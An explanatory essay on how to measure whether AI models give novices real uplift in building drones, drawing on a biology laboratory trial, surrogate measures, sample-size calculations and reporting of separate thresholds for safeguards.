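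Even a large set of drone studies could link an early measure only to performance in use, so analysts would have to judge how that performance relates to harm. Forecasters have made a similar judgment in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the novice biology trial to go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, a much smaller increase in risk than in the measure. Their risk forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers, but agreement among forecasters can't confirm the link between uplift and harm.

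### How each measure could mislead

AI could plausibly improve the score on any of the four drone measures without improving performance in use, or improve performance in use without improving the score.

| Measure | Better score, no better in use | Better in use, no better score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a working prototype | Teams build the same fragile drone sooner | Teams spend the time they save on extra tests, finish no sooner and build a better drone |
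| Task success rate in a demonstration | The model tunes the software to the demonstration course | Nearly every team passes anyway, and the model removes rarer faults |
| Reliability in calm conditions | The model fixes the faults that appear in calm air, but wind still defeats the drone | Calm flights were already dependable, and the model helps only in wind |
| Robustness | The model prepares the drone for the tested stressors, but users meet different ones | The model helps a team adapt quickly to changes that nobody tested |

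Success under stress is the best stand-in for performance in use, provided the stressors come from a realistic threat model. A single demonstration doesn't test reliability or performance in difficult conditions. Repeated flights in easy conditions test reliability, but a good stress test also covers difficult conditions and misses mainly what the researchers failed to foresee.

Time saved is harder to use as a stand-in for harm. Halving the time to a prototype adds little danger if the team would have finished anyway, but it could add much more if they would otherwise have run out of money or patience. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they also count the teams that give up.

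The early measures are better evidence that harm is unlikely than that it is likely. A drone has to complete the task once before it can do so dependably, so if almost no team with a model achieves even one success, similar people are unlikely to build a dependable drone. A successful demonstration doesn't show that they are likely to build one. The inference from a low success rate applies only to people with about the same skill, time and tools as the participants, and it may no longer hold once a better model is available.

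### Novices in a biology laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research nonprofit Active Site, is the best case for comparing strong model scores with measured human results. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by someone who helped run the trial.

The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

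| What researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| A model alone, on virology troubleshooting questions | Better than 94% of experts |
| Novices on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Novices in the laboratory, on all three core tasks | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

The middle row comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026). Models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full benefit. The three rows involve different tasks and partly different models, but the contrast is still large. AI greatly improved what novices could do at a computer, and nobody has shown a comparable gain at the laboratory bench.

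Fewer people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still counts against the 15-point gain the forecasters expected, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to 7 points.

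Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. It also describes the chance of completing the core tasks as the product of the chances for each task, but the tasks weren't independent. In the internet group, 55%, 18% and 12% of participants passed the three tasks. If the tasks had been independent, about 1.2% would have passed all three, but 6.6% did, so the successes were concentrated in the same people.

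Intermediate measures could detect smaller differences, but two of them were poor guides. Each task had an official halfway mark. In virus production, 13% of each group reached it, which suggests no uplift, but 18% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group passed the task itself, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. More people in the AI group passed the task (14) than reached its halfway mark (10), probably because the two marks measured different things and the researchers had later lowered the standard for passing.

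The other poor guide was whether participants had requested the right materials in the DNA assembly task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the AI group's laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Because only 12 people completed the task, the original count had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

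On the corrected count, the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), so bad advice from the models probably mattered more than it had seemed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

### What carries over to drones

Drone researchers should expect a similar gap between a model's scores and what people achieve with it, and should check intermediate measures against final results before relying on them.

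The size of the effect doesn't carry over to drones. Drone software is computer work, so it is closer to the tasks on which novices became four times as accurate. A builder can run a program in a simulator within seconds and give the error message back to the model, whereas a mistake with living cells may take days to show. Assembling an aircraft, the slow part of Matt Smith's project, is more like laboratory work. Professional scientists seem to see a similar split. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

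The models have changed as well. Participants in the biology trial had to ask a chatbot good questions and judge its answers, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Newer models can write, run and correct software with little supervision, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the robot dog in Project Fetch. A novice now needs less skill to get good code from a model, but wiring up a drone still takes almost as much skill as before.

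Success also means different things in the two fields. One person who completes the whole biological sequence once might be able to cause a catastrophe, so it makes sense to count completions. A single drone can do only limited harm, so a drone study also has to measure repeated success.

### An invented study with two groups

Suppose researchers compare drone teams with and without an AI model and get these results. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows how large each group would have to be for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

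| Measure | Without a model | With a model | Uplift | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to a prototype | 20 days | 10 days | 2 times | About 33 teams |
| Demonstration success | 60% | 90% | 1.5 times | 29 attempts |
| Success over repeated sorties | 30% | 45% | 1.5 times | 160 attempts |
| Success under stress | 10% | 12% | 1.2 times | About 3,800 attempts |

The figure for time assumes that every team finishes and that teams finish at a constant rate. For the success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of attempts per group is

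*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For the demonstration, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.09) ÷ 0.09, or 29 attempts after rounding up. The stress test needs many more attempts because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, which is 2 percentage points instead of 30.

Both uplifts are 1.5 times, but the model raises demonstration success by 30 percentage points, from 60% to 90%, and repeated success by only 15, from 30% to 45%. The uplift in demonstration success also can't exceed 1.67 times, because a rate that starts at 60% would then reach 100%. A study should therefore publish the success rates as well as their ratio.

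Flights by the same team aren't independent, so these sample sizes need the same correction as repeated flights in one place. With ten sorties per team and a correlation of 0.2 within each team, the study needs 2.8 times as many flights (1 + 9 × 0.2). Measuring repeated sorties would then take about 45 teams per group, a large but feasible study. The stress test would take about 1,070 teams per group, and would still need about 770 even if each team could fly an unlimited number of times.

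Researchers on a budget will therefore tend to choose the measures furthest from harm. They can partly avoid this by testing under milder stress, which requires fewer attempts. The success rates of 30% and 36% in the earlier wind example also give an uplift of 1.2 times, but about 960 independent attempts per group are enough to detect it.

They can also accept an uncertain answer and publish the interval. These 95% intervals are for a study with 50 teams per group and ten sorties per team in each setting, assuming the observed rates exactly match those in the table.

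| Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration success | 30 points | 14 to 46 points |
| Success over repeated sorties | 15 points | 5 to 25 points |
| Success under stress | 2 points | −4 to 8 points |

The study provides good evidence that the gain under stress is no more than about 8 points, which may be all a decision-maker needs to know. The study can't rule out a small gain, so the last row shouldn't be summarised as "no uplift under stress".

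### What to report together

A study could publish four results for each group:

- the time to pass a hard stopping test, as a full curve that includes unfinished teams
- the success rate of each team's final version over repeated sorties, with an interval that allows for the grouping of flights by team
- retained performance under stress, beside the two success rates that produce it
- the cost in money, working hours and wrecked aircraft, including the cost per success

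Cost belongs in the list because a group might do better only by flying, and crashing, more aircraft.

Both groups should have the same deadline, and teams that finish early should be free to keep improving their drones. If the ten days that the model saves are useful, they should lead to better drones by the deadline. This design also allows a rough version of Prentice's check, in which researchers compare teams that finished at about the same time. If the final drones of teams with and without the model differ in quality, finishing time doesn't reflect the model's whole effect.

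Researchers should choose one primary measure before the study starts. If they test four independent measures at the 5% level and the model has no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one will look significant is 19%. Repeated success at the deadline, on a moderately difficult course, is a good default because it is closer to real use than a demonstration and still affordable. If the threat is someone who needs only one success and can easily try again, the share of teams that succeed at least once within a fixed budget would be a better measure.

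The plan should state the rule for success, the conditions, the number of flights, how to count teams that drop out and the smallest uplift that would matter. Researchers can then test the other measures in a fixed order and stop at the first result that isn't significant, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* provides a checklist for planning medical trials, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* covers published results.

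Study plans sometimes have to change. After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the original was unrealistic with the materials provided. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they learned which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour a particular result.

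Results will also go out of date quickly. According to METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every new model. A drone study could serve the same purpose if it kept the same course and pass marks each time.

### The case against one combined score

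A single score would be easier to track and to write into policy, but it would not distinguish a model that helps people build better drones from one that only helps them build the same drones sooner. The model in the invented study does help people build better drones, and its four uplifts average 1.55. A model that made teams 3.2 times as fast and changed nothing else would get the same score.

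Weighting the measures doesn't solve this, because the right weights depend on the threat. They would be different for someone planning a single attempt than for an organisation planning hundreds. Demonstration success and repeated success also overlap, so an average partly counts the same improvement twice. Worse, a large gain in speed could cancel out a fall in performance under stress in that average.

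METR advises AI companies to think in advance about which trial results would call for stronger safeguards. Companies could set a separate threshold for each measure, since a yes-or-no decision doesn't require averaging them. For example, a company might act if novices using its model succeeded on half of their sorties under stress, or if the cost per success fell below a stated amount. Readers could then see which result led to the decision and dispute that threshold without reopening the others.
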